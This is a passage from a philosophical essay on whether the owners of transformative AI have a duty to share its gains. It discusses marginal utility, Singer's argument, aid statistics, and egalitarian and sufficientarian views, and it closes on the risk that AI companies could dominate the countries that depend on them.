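The same exponent applies to help that raises incomes by a percentage, such as an AI adviser that makes every farm 10 percent more productive. At η = 1, this gain is worth as much to an American farmer as to a Malawian one. Nico, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which evaluates charities for donors, calculates that at η = 1.87 the same percentage gain is worth about 75 times as much in Malawi as in the United States, and 3.4 times as much in Malawi as in Kenya. Founders Pledge and the charity evaluator GiveWell had been using an η of 1 to compare places but at least 1.59 to compare years. They therefore gave a percentage gain less weight if the recipients would be richer in the future, but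 made no such adjustment for people who were already richer. Nico argues for using one value for both comparisons.

Diminishing marginal utility can also give countries a selfish reason to agree early to share the gains. Nobody is sure who will build the most advanced AI, so Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest a kind of insurance. Suppose two countries compete, each with an even chance of ending up with $100,000 per person while the other gets $25,000. If they agree in advance to split the proceeds, both are certain of $62,500. Someone with an η of 1 would value the gamble the same as a certain $50,000, so both do better by agreeing. This argument works without anyone caring about foreigners or comparing one person's well-being with another's. But it depends on the outcome being uncertain, and it offers little to a country like Malawi, which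 has almost no chance of winning and so brings almost nothing to the pool.

### Whether income tracks well-being

Income explains only a small part of why some people are more satisfied with their lives than others. Layard and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.2 in their German data, where income had to quadruple to raise a person's rating by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The welfare argument can still hold, because it depends on how much more a dollar does for a poor person than for a rich one, and that ratio can be large even if the dollar does little for either. The weak effect of income matters more when choosing between cash and something else, such as vaccines.

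Another worry is that happiness may cause income, because cheerful people may find better jobs. The German and British surveys followed the same people over several years, and changes in income went along with changes in happiness in much the same way. Experiments give even better evidence. Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Paying for Happiness*, studied 3,365 very poor households in Malawi after the government chose half of the village clusters at random to receive regular cash. After a year of payments, caregivers in the households that received cash were more satisfied with their lives and more hopeful about the future than those in the other villages. The experiment also supports the premise that gains can reach the poor, at least where a government can hand out cash.

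Dwyer and Dunn gave the same kind of cash transfer to randomly chosen people in several economies. According to *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, a commentary on the experiment, recipients' well-being rose for at least six months, and poorer recipients gained more. The donors were millionaires, who probably lost much less well-being than the recipients gained in total.

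It is harder to tell whether people value income itself or having more than their neighbours. Average happiness in many countries has barely changed as they became richer, a puzzle known as the Easterlin paradox. Layard and colleagues cannot resolve it, because their method removes all differences between countries and between years. If rank explains much of the effect of income, a transfer that enriches a whole country would do less good than surveys within countries suggest, since nobody in it would move up relative to their neighbours. The Malawian programme doesn't settle this either, because it paid only the poorest households in each village, so they also gained relative to their neighbours. Rank cannot explain the whole effect for people who lack food or medicine, though, and surveys miss one of the largest benefits of money for them, which is that more of their children survive.

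Comparisons between more and less equal countries also pose a problem for the welfare argument. *Inequality and Social Rank* describes a simulation, with η at 1.26, in which the richest tenth of people in a fairly unequal country give a quarter of their income to the poorest tenth. The well-being of the poorest rises by about 11 percent and that of the richest falls by about 1 percent. (The percentages mean little, because the utility function has no natural zero.) More equal countries should therefore be happier on average than unequal ones with the same mean income, but studies have often failed to find this. The effect may be hard to detect because income has a small effect on satisfaction and countries differ in many other ways. The experiments are better evidence because they change only how much money people have.

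### Comparing one person's well-being with another's

The argument requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and some economists and philosophers doubt that this makes sense. Two people who both rate their well-being "7" may feel quite different. Layard and colleagues reply that if everyone used the scale in their own way, the answers would show little pattern, but income, unemployment and marriage have similar effects in survey after survey. People's ratings of themselves also agree fairly well with how friends and even strangers rate them, and with activity in parts of the brain involved in emotion.

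Everyone may also distort the scale in the same way. In one experiment, people rated how long noises lasted. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the longer noises ratings that were too close together, but when the scale had no upper limit, their ratings were roughly proportional to the true lengths. If people compress their happiness ratings in the same way, a rich person's gain looks smaller than it is, and the estimate of η is too high. Layard and colleagues found some compression, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only from 1.3 to about 1.2. The correction is small because rich and poor people in the same country tend to give similar answers, so the distortion affects both about equally. The distortion could matter more in comparisons between countries whose average answers are several points apart.

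This conclusion might hold even if our comparisons of well-being between rich and poor are badly wrong. At η = 1, a dollar would do as much for the person on $70,000 as for the one on $1,000 only if the same percentage rise in income added 70 times as much to the richer person's well-being. A similar calculation applies to people who don't think everyone counts equally. Someone who gives a foreigner's well-being a hundredth of the weight of a fellow citizen's should still favour the transfer at η = 1.5, but not at η = 1.

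### What adding up permits

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention an objection from John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, that a morality which aims only at the best overall outcome allows some people to be sacrificed for others. Tiny gains for many people can outweigh large losses for a few. Suppose a new AI system gives a billion people on $10,000 a year another $10 each, and halves the incomes of a million garment workers on $1,000. At η = 1, total well-being goes up. At η = 2 it goes down, but it would go up if the billion each gained a little over $100 instead. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would reject more such trades, but most of them also add up benefits and would accept some.

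This objection is weaker against sharing AI's gains than against many other policies, because the people who lose are better off than those who gain, and each could lose only a little. It does apply to the choice of which poor people receive the money. A programme that maximised total well-being would favour people who are cheap to reach, and might pass over a war zone where people are poorer but each delivery costs ten times as much.

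## The duty to help when helping is cheap

The welfare argument shows at most that sharing AI's gains would do more good than keeping them. A company or government can accept this and still keep the money, because most people regard some good acts as optional. They admire a colleague who gives away a third of her income, but they don't accuse colleagues who give less of wrongdoing. An argument that the owners of AI have a duty to share therefore needs a further premise about when people must help.

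### Singer's argument

The philosopher Peter Singer offered the best-known premise of this kind in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost about £464 million, but the world had given only £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous donors, had given less than £15 million, though it had already spent £275 million on developing the supersonic airliner Concorde.

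Singer assumes that it is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medical care. He adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His factual premise is that people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things that matter far less than a life, such as new clothes when their old ones are still warm. It follows that they ought to give, and that keeping the money is wrong.

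To support the principle, Singer imagines someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The walker ought to wade in, even though it means muddy clothes. Singer argues that it makes no difference if the person in need is a refugee thousands of miles away whom millions of others could also help. Distance used to make it hard to know what help people needed, but relief workers on the spot can now direct the money. Nor does it matter that others could help, since a walker who sees people standing idle around the pond must still save the child.

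It seems unfair to ask anyone for more than £5 if £5 from everyone in a similar position would be enough. Singer replies that this would be true if everyone else gave £5. Because not everyone does, a person who gives more prevents suffering that would otherwise happen.

### How much a duty can cost

Taken literally, the principle is very demanding. Singer concludes that people should keep giving until another gift would cause them and their families as much suffering as it relieved, which in 1971 meant living almost as poorly as a refugee. Slater (2021) points out in *Miller's Tale* that even someone who gives away 30 percent of their income and volunteers twice a week would be doing wrong by this standard. Many philosophers think this result shows that the principle is false. Singer thinks the fault lies with ordinary standards, which depend heavily on what other people do. A demand that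 a rich man give half his income will sound absurd in a place where giving 5 percent counts as very generous.

Singer also offers a more moderate principle, that we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur objected that people could sincerely regard fashionable clothes as morally significant. Singer conceded in a later postscript that the moderate principle makes the duty too easy to avoid.

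Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a weaker premise, that we ought to achieve something extraordinarily good if we can do so with little sacrifice. This requires us to save the child in the pond, but it doesn't require us to give away so much that we live like refugees.

It is less clear that sharing AI's gains would be a minor cost, given what companies spend on building the systems. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge the cost relative to the gain, and that the gain from sharing a transformative technology with the whole world would be vast. But by that standard even a large sacrifice can count as minor, and the weaker premise was meant to avoid demanding large sacrifices. Suppose someone who earns $70,000 gives half of it to 35 people who earn $1,000 each, doubling their incomes. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the recipients together gain 35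 times as much as the giver loses. Compared with that gain, half of the giver's income looks like a minor cost, so the weaker premise would require nearly as much as Singer does.

Richard Miller's *Beneficence, duty and distance* (2004) takes the opposite view of sacrifice. Under his Principle of Sympathy, people's general readiness to help the needy should be so strong that any more would carry a significant risk of making their own lives worse, but it need not be stronger than that. In Miller's sense, giving up a worthwhile goal, such as a deep appreciation of music, makes a life worse, but going without an occasional treat does not. He holds that no amount of good for others cancels out the loss of such a goal.

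Slater mainly objects that the principle excuses the wrong people. One of Miller's examples is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's character Louis, who builds his life around extremely refined food and drink. The principle lets Louis spend everything he has on them. The rich have the most opportunity to develop such tastes, and they could also help the most. Gabriel (2018), in *The Problem with Yuppie Ethics*, argues that the permission to favour oneself can be no stronger than the reasons for it. If the reason is that people need room for their own projects, it protects a musician's spending on lessons much more than someone's spending on a tenth house.

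Which view of cost is right matters a lot for ordinary earners, but less for those who would receive most of an AI windfall. A founder who gains $10 billion and gives away $9 billion still has $1 billion, and few worthwhile goals cost more than that, so Miller's principle would also require a very large gift. This doesn't apply to a retired teacher whose pension fund owns a few AI shares. Sharing a model also costs less than building one, because serving one more user is cheap once the model exists. Companies might build less if they expected to share, but that is an objection about incentives, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors need a fair return.

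### How wealth makes generosity cheap

If AI made its owners rich enough, they could help others a great deal at a cost that even Miller would call small. Bostrom and colleagues develop this idea for superintelligent AI, which they expect could multiply world output many times. They imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of it would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment.

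For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, those payments come to $304 trillion a year. For that to be 5 percent of world output, output would have to be about $6 quadrillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries, so it would have to grow roughly 50- to 75-fold. In 2017 the same payments would have cost almost four times world output at market exchange rates.

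That growth amounts to about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. But the economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, thinks that once machines can do everything people can, the economy might double every year or even every month.

Their other example is a single state so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. This assumes much more wealth. If an excellent life takes the same $40,000 a year, the state would need an output of $304 quadrillion, about 3,750 times world output in 2017. A poor state's choice between giving 0.1 percent and giving nothing would change little abroad, but the same choice by this state would decide whether billions of people stay poor. Giving 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent might make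 little further difference.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in such a world, the most important thing is that generosity is not zero. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter that mathematicians use for a very small positive number. They illustrate it with a planner who cares mainly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming in a poor economy, but once people are rich enough, even this slight concern is enough to discourage it. A planner with no concern for animals would never discourage it, however rich the economy became.

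Singer's donor is poor compared with the need, so each gift leaves millions of people still to help. A sufficiently rich donor could meet the whole need and be finished, which greatly reduces the problem of demandingness. The argument also doesn't depend on a particular moral theory, since someone who is unsure whether they owe foreigners anything can help for very little money in case they do.

### The price of ending poverty today

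If low costs and slight concern were enough to produce help, the world should already have dealt with extreme poverty. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, used household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to estimate the cost of ending it with cash. Because officials cannot see exactly how poor each household is, some money goes to people who don't need it, and a realistic programme costs 5.5 times as much as one that gives every poor person exactly what they lack. Even so, reducing the global poverty rate to 1 percent would cost only about 0.3 percent of world output, or $318 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

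*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a firm with profits of $5 trillion, which could pay this bill with about 6 percent of them. But the main donor countries could already pay the full cost with just under half a percent of their combined national income, which is about $67 trillion. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent.

In 2025 these governments gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their national income, down from 0.34 percent the year before. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, compiles the aid statistics and calculates that aid fell by 23.1 percent after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest drop on record. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the 0.7 percent target. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and now gives a smaller share of its income than any of the other 33 donors, according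 to the broadcaster DW.

Much official aid never reaches the poorest people. About 13 percent of it paid for hosting refugees inside donor countries, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), and Ukraine received more than all of sub-Saharan Africa.

*ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (OECD, 2026) forecasts that aid will fall another 6.9 percent in 2026, to 0.23 percent of national income, and reach 0.21 percent by 2028. Aid for malaria control could be up to 60 percent lower in 2026 than in 2024. The OECD attributes the cuts to political choices, because aid would have grown by 1.4 percent in 2026 if governments had kept giving the same share of national income.

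These governments give too little even by a lenient standard. The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that nobody has to give so much that they end up worse off than if everyone did their part. Slater thinks this standard is too lenient, since what a person owes can depend oddly on how many others could help. But if each donor government did its part, ending extreme poverty would cost it about half a percent of national income, and most give less than that for all purposes combined.

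Greater wealth has not reliably made countries more generous. Donor countries' economies grew by 1.7 percent in 2025, while their aid fell by almost a quarter. But Norway and Luxembourg, which are among the richest countries per person, give the largest shares of national income. Sweden has met the 0.7 percent target for about half a century, so voters can tolerate this level of giving for a long time. However, current budgets would take Sweden below the target in 2028 for the first time since 1974, according to Global Bar Magazine's *OECD-DAC* (2026).

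The abundance argument doesn't require rich people to become more generous, which these figures suggest is unlikely. If the world economy reached $6 quadrillion and donors still gave 0.26 percent of it, as they did in 2025, they would give almost $16 trillion a year. Even if only an eighth of that reached the 811 million people who are extremely poor today, each of them would get about $2,400 a year, more than twice the poverty line. Total giving would fall below today's level only if the share given away fell by a factor of more than 50.

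Such a fall is possible. Governments halved some aid budgets within two years without any change in what their countries could afford. If a handful of people controlled most of the world's income, global generosity would depend on whether those people cared about anyone else. Bostrom and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by ensuring that many actors with different values have some influence over the future.

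### Givers who always want more

The abundance argument also assumes that rich people eventually run out of important things to buy for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues limit the argument to "resource-satiable" values, which a certain amount of money can satisfy almost completely, such as the desire that nobody should go hungry. But rich people and governments may have other desires with no such limit, and this affects how much they give.

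A ruler who wants to settle as many stars as possible, and who values the millionth as highly as the first, would gain no new reason to give by getting richer. Each dollar sent abroad is a dollar less for spaceships, and the ruler loses as much by giving it away at an income of $100 trillion as at $1 trillion. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity could reach at least 10¹⁸ stars, so such a ruler would not run out of uses for money.

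Military power is a more familiar example, because a country's safety depends on how its forces compare with those of its rivals. If both sides double their spending, neither is safer and both have less to give. *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (SIPRI, 2026), from a Swedish peace research institute, describes major donors now putting military spending ahead of aid. Transformative AI would let rivals spend far more on weapons without making either feel secure enough to stop. An agreement might help, since two rivals with equal budgets would stay level if each gave away 5 percent. Apart from the cost, a government may also object to giving if it fears that a poor country would become a stronger rival once it was rich.

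Status works in much the same way for individuals, because a person who wants to be the richest in the world never has enough while someone else is close behind. Such givers can still be generous, but only if they care about other people enough to accept a real loss, and growth will do little to persuade them. The abundance argument is therefore most convincing for people who mainly want comfortable lives, and least convincing for ambitious founders and competing states, who may control most of the income.

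### The human right to benefit from science

An argument from human rights starts from what the recipient can demand, whereas all the arguments so far start from what the giver can do without sacrificing too much. If a starving person has a right to food, then someone who was supposed to provide it and did not has wronged that person in particular, and not feeling generous does not excuse the failure.

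Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, includes a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates pushed for this right because they saw access to science as necessary for economic development. The same article protects authors' and inventors' interests in their own work, so it does not determine how much of the benefit should go to them and how much to everyone else.

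Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their argument on a narrower idea of human rights than this text might allow, one concerned with the basic needs that people must meet to live a minimally decent life, such as food, shelter, healthcare and education. A person has a claim to a technology when they need it to meet one of these needs, as when a drug is the only way to stop an epidemic. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would extend this to cases where the technology is the best feasible way but not the only one. By the stricter test, few people have a right to AI yet, because most don't need it to get food or treatment. People may still have a right to food that AI profits could pay for.

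It is harder to say who must provide these things. On one view, a person's own government must do it first, and the duty passes to richer countries or others with the means only if that government cannot or will not act. On another view, everyone has the duty directly but can choose how to fulfil it. An AI company could have obligations on either view, especially if it controlled the only technology that would help.

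Because the rights come from basic needs, they entitle people only to what meets those needs. Someone with enough food, a good doctor and a decent school cannot use this argument to claim more, even if the owners of AI have a million times as much. Giving everyone $40,000 a year and the healthcare that Bostrom and colleagues imagine would probably satisfy these rights completely.

The threshold can rise, though. Nobody in 1900 could claim a right to antibiotics, since there were none, but a country that denied them to sick children today would be violating the children's rights. If AI made it cheap to cure most cancers, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's reasoning implies that a cure would become part of a minimally decent life. People's claims could keep growing for as long as AI kept making better medicine and education possible, but they would never depend on how much the richest people had.

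## The equality argument: what is wrong with a gap

The equality argument concerns the gap itself, so unlike claims based on basic needs, it can still apply once everyone's needs are met. But people object to gaps for different reasons, and some philosophers who sound like egalitarians do not object to gaps at all.

Suppose transformative AI raises income per person from $50,000 to $500,000 in rich countries and from $2,000 to $10,000 in poor countries. People in poor countries now earn five times as much as before. But income per person in rich countries has gone from 25 times that in poor countries to 50 times, and the difference in dollars has grown about tenfold.

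### Four views that sound alike

Some people think equality is good in itself, a view the philosopher Derek Parfit describes in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) as the belief that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. To separate this from worries about envy or conflict, he imagines a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half of humanity has a well-being level of 200 and half has 100, but neither half knows that the other exists, so the gap has no bad effects. Anyone who would prefer everybody to be at 140 because of the gap must think the gap is bad in itself. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, holds this view about gaps that people neither chose nor deserved, which he considers unfair.

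Prioritarians may also prefer 140 for everyone, but their reason is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The 40 units that the poorer half would gain can therefore outweigh the 60 that the richer half would lose. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and they would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them. Likewise, a prioritarian would care just as much about a badly off person if nobody were better off.

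Prioritarians go further than the welfare argument by giving extra weight to the well-being of people who are worse off. Suppose a dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone on $10,000 as to someone on $500,000. A prioritarian who also gives the poorer person's well-being twice the weight would value giving the dollar to that person 100 times as much as giving it to the richer one.

Harry Frankfurt (2015), in *On Inequality*, denies that economic inequality is objectionable in itself. He defends sufficientarianism, the view that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter who had more. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, supports a version of this view with a case set in Beverly Hills, where someone can give fine wine either to ten rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people. Crisp sees no reason to favour the ten because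 they are worse off. He concludes that we give priority to the worse off out of compassion, and that compassion stops at some threshold. On his view, any non-trivial benefit to people below the threshold takes priority over any benefit to people above it.

Elizabeth Anderson and other defenders of relational equality care about people's standing towards one another. They object when some people can command, exploit or look down on others. A gap in income matters to them if it leads to such relations. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recall Adam Smith's remark that a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear among others without shame. Arneson (2014) is not convinced that equal standing has value in itself, and asks its defenders to explain which social inequalities are bad in themselves and why.

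### When everyone gains and the gap widens

Prioritarians must welcome the outcome in the AI case, because both groups gain and the poor group's gains count for more. They have no reason to regret the doubled ratio. They would still want more money to go to the poor, although each dollar is less urgent than when people lived on $2,000.

For sufficientarians, whether the gap matters depends on how much is enough. Suppose the poor have an income of $10,000 a year, or about $27 a day, which is somewhat more than the average person in the world consumes today. If $8,000 is enough, the remaining gap doesn't matter. If enough is $15,000, raising the incomes of the poor takes priority over any further gain to the rich. Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* proposes two thresholds, one fixed and one that changes with relative fairness, so the poor might still have a claim under the second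 after reaching the first.

Crisp's strict priority below the threshold has odd results. Suppose the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and everyone else is at 26. Crisp accepts that raising that person to 24 is better than raising everyone else to 100, however many they are. Knight thinks this gives the threshold too much weight and that sufficientarians should balance the threshold against other aims. Ordinary prioritarians have the opposite problem. In another of Crisp's examples, their weights can make it better to give a very good chocolate to each of 15,000 well-off people than to relieve the severe pain of ten badly off people.

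A believer in equality will probably say that the AI case is better overall but worse in one respect, because the gap has widened. It is less clear how to measure the inequality. The table shows incomes before and after AI, and two further changes that could follow, assuming equal numbers of rich and poor people.

| Situation | Rich income | Poor income | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $2,000 | 25 | $48,000 |
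| After AI | $500,000 | $10,000 | 50 | $490,000 |
| After AI, then all incomes fall by half | $250,000 | $5,000 | 50 | $245,000 |
| After AI, then each rich person gives $10,000 to a poor person | $490,000 | $20,000 | 24.5 | $470,000 |

A slump that halves all incomes also halves the absolute gap between rich and poor, though it helps nobody. A transfer that doubles poor people's incomes and costs the rich 2 percent of theirs barely narrows that gap, but it brings the ratio of rich to poor incomes below its level before AI. Temkin nevertheless thinks the absolute difference matters. If some people are at level 20 and others at level 10, and both levels rise a hundredfold, he considers the inequality worse, even though the ratio is the same and everybody is much better off.

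Parfit's principle is about how well off people are, which neither column measures. Whether the gap in well-being grows depends on η, which sets how fast extra dollars lose value as income rises. At η = 1 the gap grows, because the tenfold rise in rich people's incomes adds more well-being than the fivefold rise in poor people's. But if η is above about 1.1, the $8,000 that each poor person gains adds more well-being than the $450,000 that each rich person gains, so the gap shrinks. At η = 1.5 it shrinks by about half. Since η is probably between 1 and 2, someone who values equal well-being might welcome the change even on grounds of equality, but someone who values equal resources could not.

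Whether the change harms poor people's standing depends on who controls the AI and what the poor have to do to keep using it, so it can't be inferred from the incomes.

### Levelling down

Suppose that after AI has made everyone richer, a solar storm wrecks the rich countries' data centres. Their incomes fall from $500,000 to $10,000 while poor people's stay at $10,000, so the inequality is gone. If inequality is bad in itself, then the storm was in one way a change for the better, though it helped nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. In the usual, harsher example, half the people in the world are blind, and the same view implies that it would be in one way better if the other half went blind too.

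Egalitarians can reply that other things matter besides equality. Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He does not conclude that anyone should blind the sighted, because their loss matters far more than the gain in equality. He adds that other ideals, such as maximising well-being, also have terrible implications if people pursue them alone.

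This shows that egalitarians need not favour levelling down. Their critics can accept this, because they object to the claim that the storm is good in any way at all. Parfit (2012) points out that a moral theory can give the right verdict overall and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

Temkin therefore attacks the principle that he thinks gives the objection its force, which he calls the Slogan. It holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. He offers two counterexamples. In the first, a generation has children at once and uses up the resources they will need, when it could have waited and saved. These children have worse lives than the different children who would have been born later. The policy is not worse for the early children, since they would not otherwise exist, yet it seems worse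 than waiting. In the second, mass murderers fare better than saints in the afterlife, which seems bad even if it is worse for nobody.

Crisp agrees that the Slogan is false but thinks a narrower principle is enough: when a choice does not affect who will exist, a feature of an outcome that leaves someone undeservedly worse off can count in the outcome's favour only if it makes someone else better off. This principle makes exceptions for the wasteful generation and the murderers, while still implying that the storm was in no way an improvement. Temkin can fairly ask why unfair inequality should not be an exception too. Crisp also suggests that our concern for relative fairness began as envy, which sympathy then extended to other people's disadvantages. He offers this only as a hypothesis, and someone could propose an equally unflattering origin for compassion.

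Prioritarianism avoids the objection, because prioritarians see nothing good in a loss that helps nobody. Temkin, drawing on Ingmar Persson, replies that prioritarians also judge outcomes by more than what is good for people, since they think it is better for a given benefit to go to a poor person than to a rich one. That is true, but every improvement they recognise is still an improvement for somebody, unlike the improvement egalitarians see in the storm. Parfit himself finds the objection strong but not decisive.

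Another response is that inequality matters only when someone has treated others unjustly. People who hold this view can say that the worse off are entitled to be raised up but not to have others brought down. But many versions of the view apply only among members of one community, so they don't cover the largest gaps, which are between countries.

Sharing AI's gains benefits the poor, so it is not levelling down. The levelling-down objection applies to policies such as slowing AI in rich countries merely to stop them pulling ahead, if nobody in poor countries would benefit. The objection still weakens the claim that a wider gap is by itself a reason to share more. When the rich get richer and the poor stay where they are, a prioritarian has the same reason as before to value each benefit to the poor.

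### The accident of birthplace

The equality argument is easiest to apply to AI through the luck of where people are born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the case roughly as follows:

1. Where people are born largely determines how well off they are.
2. Nobody chooses or deserves their birthplace.
3. It is unfair, and therefore bad, if some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own.
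4. People who can reduce this unfairness have a duty to help do so.
5. Sharing the gains from AI would reduce it.
6. Therefore, those who control the gains have a duty to share them.

*Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), by the economist Branko Milanovic, provides some of the best evidence for the first premise. Milanovic used household surveys from 118 countries, covering 94 percent of the world's people, and adjusted incomes for differences in prices. He divided each country's population into 100 equal groups, from poorest to richest. Country alone explained almost three-quarters of the variation in income among all these groups when every country counted equally, and about two-thirds when larger countries counted for more.

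In 2008, the year most of this data comes from, the poorest 1 percent of Germans had about $2,200 a year each. Only about 40 percent of people in China had more than that, and an even smaller share of people in India did. China has become much richer since then, so today's figures would be different.

Milanovic's method uses the country where people live, which differs from their country of birth for less than 3 percent of the world's people. The remaining quarter or third of the variation in income has to cover parents' wealth, sex, race and luck as well as effort. So effort can explain only a small part of the differences in income across the world, though it may explain more of the difference between two neighbours. Growing up in a poor country also affects people's schooling and health, so the figures do not show that a Congolese farmer would earn an average American income after moving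 to Ohio.

Birthplace affects survival and education as well as income. According to UNICEF figures cited by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Our World in Data's *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2019) finds that birthplace is the strongest determinant of people's living standards, including life expectancy and education.

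In VoxEU's *Income inequality and citizenship*, Milanovic predicts that faster growth in poor countries will reduce the advantage of being born in a rich one, but not remove it, even after a century. Class might then matter more than location, as it did in the mid-nineteenth century. AI could make either one matter more. In the invented case, birthplace matters more than before. But if most of the income goes to a few thousand shareholders, an American without shares may have more in common with a Kenyan without shares than with the shareholders.

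Few people dispute the second premise, but it doesn't show that advantages should be divided equally. Parfit compares unearned advantages to manna that falls from the sky into only some people's laps. The lucky ones did nothing to earn it, so they have no principled objection if there is a moral reason to redistribute it. A utilitarian could agree that luck doesn't justify anyone's advantage and still send the manna wherever it does the most good. Making equality the aim requires the third premise, which anyone persuaded by the levelling-down objection will reject.

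The fifth premise raises the practical question of why the fortunate should share technology and not simply money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that access to earlier technologies such as electricity shaped countries' opportunities for generations, and that large transfers of money are not happening anyway. The second reason is a little weak when the proposal is to share AI profits, which is also a transfer of money and may meet the same resistance.

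### Whether bad luck creates a duty

Many people accept that the world is unfair but deny that they must do anything about it. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite here, is the best-known source for this position. On such a view, I owe you something if I have wronged you, or perhaps if we share certain institutions, but not just because you have had bad luck.

Parfit gives an example that explains the appeal of the view that inequality is bad in itself. We are about to hand out some goods in equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. If we wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to gather the goods up again, because no one showed favouritism. If we think unequal shares are bad in themselves, we do have a reason, and anyone who opposes redistribution has to give a reason against it.

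Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that fairness guides much of ordinary moral life, so we have a strong reason to make outcomes fairer even when nobody caused the unfairness. This mostly restates the premise. A better reply is that the drowning child in Singer's pond is also a victim of bad luck that no passer-by caused, yet a passer-by has a duty to help, so bad luck can create duties.

But the child in the rescue case is drowning, which is far worse than merely having less than others. If one person inherits a house with twelve bedrooms and her neighbour inherits one with nine, the neighbour has no obvious claim on her. The duty to rescue seems to come from how badly off the child is, as a prioritarian or sufficientarian would expect. The argument from birthplace is therefore most convincing while people born in the wrong place are also poor in absolute terms. They might still have a strong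 claim with an income of $10,000 a year. But if they had $200,000 a year and the rich had $10 million, their claim would rest on the gap alone, and the objection would be hard to answer.

The comparison with the wind is also imperfect. Laws and company policies determine who may use a patented drug or an AI model, and who may move to the country where the jobs are, and people could change these rules. Parfit quotes Rawls's remark that the natural distribution is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns how institutions deal with it. Whether institutions that cross borders create duties of equality is disputed, but someone who denies that luck creates such duties could still accept that these institutions do.

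### Power over people who have enough

Gaps can also be bad because they give some people power over others. Parfit mentions this as one of inequality's effects, separate from whether inequality is bad in itself. This objection deserves more attention in the case of AI because it applies even if no one is poor.

Suppose a foreign AI company pays everyone in a country $40,000 a year. Machines do nearly all the work, so workers can't gain anything by striking, and the government has little to tax except the payments. Everyone has enough by most standards. But if the company wants a law changed or a rival kept out, the government can hardly refuse, since the payments might stop. Even if the company never makes such a demand, philosophers who follow Philip Pettit call this domination, because the company already has the power to interfere in people's lives at will. People may keep quiet or change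 their plans just in case.

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning fear something like this on a global scale. Huang works at Anthropic, and Manning co-wrote the GovAI report on benefit sharing. They point out that governments listen to citizens partly because they need tax revenue, and that business owners compromise with workers partly because they need labour. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. In the more extreme scenarios, they write, poorer countries could become permanently dependent on richer ones, in "a new global feudalism".

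Cash payments might leave this dependence in place. If people rely on them and own nothing, they have little power to object when the payments shrink. Huang and Manning therefore want to spread skills, infrastructure and ownership of AI before the wealth becomes concentrated. They worry that by the time large transfers are necessary, the owners will be strong enough to avoid them. They cite Norway, which taxes oil at 78 percent and saves the proceeds in a public fund. But Norway could do this because the oil lay off its own coast, and a country like Malawi has no such power to tax a data centre in Texas.

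The ratio between incomes matters when rich and poor compete for the same thing. Suppose the two groups in the invented case are equal in size, everyone spends 1 percent of their income on influencing international rules, and each group's influence depends on its share of the total spending. The poor group's share is almost 4 percent before AI and about 2 percent afterwards. The poor lose about half their influence, even though each of them earns and spends five times as much as before.

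In other settings, greater wealth can protect the poor. A country with five times its old income can hire better negotiators, build its own power stations and survive longer if a supplier cuts it off. Its safety also depends on whether it has other suppliers. A country with only one AI supplier may have to accept whatever terms that supplier sets, even if the income gap is small. If six AI companies compete for its business, it may be quite safe from all of them, even if their owners are thousands of times as rich as its citizens.

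For this reason, concern about domination supports giving people alternatives, but not necessarily equal incomes. These alternatives could include a second supplier, a stake in the company that it cannot take back, or a copy of the model that runs on local machines. Some of these cost the rich very little money, but may require them to give up a good deal of control.

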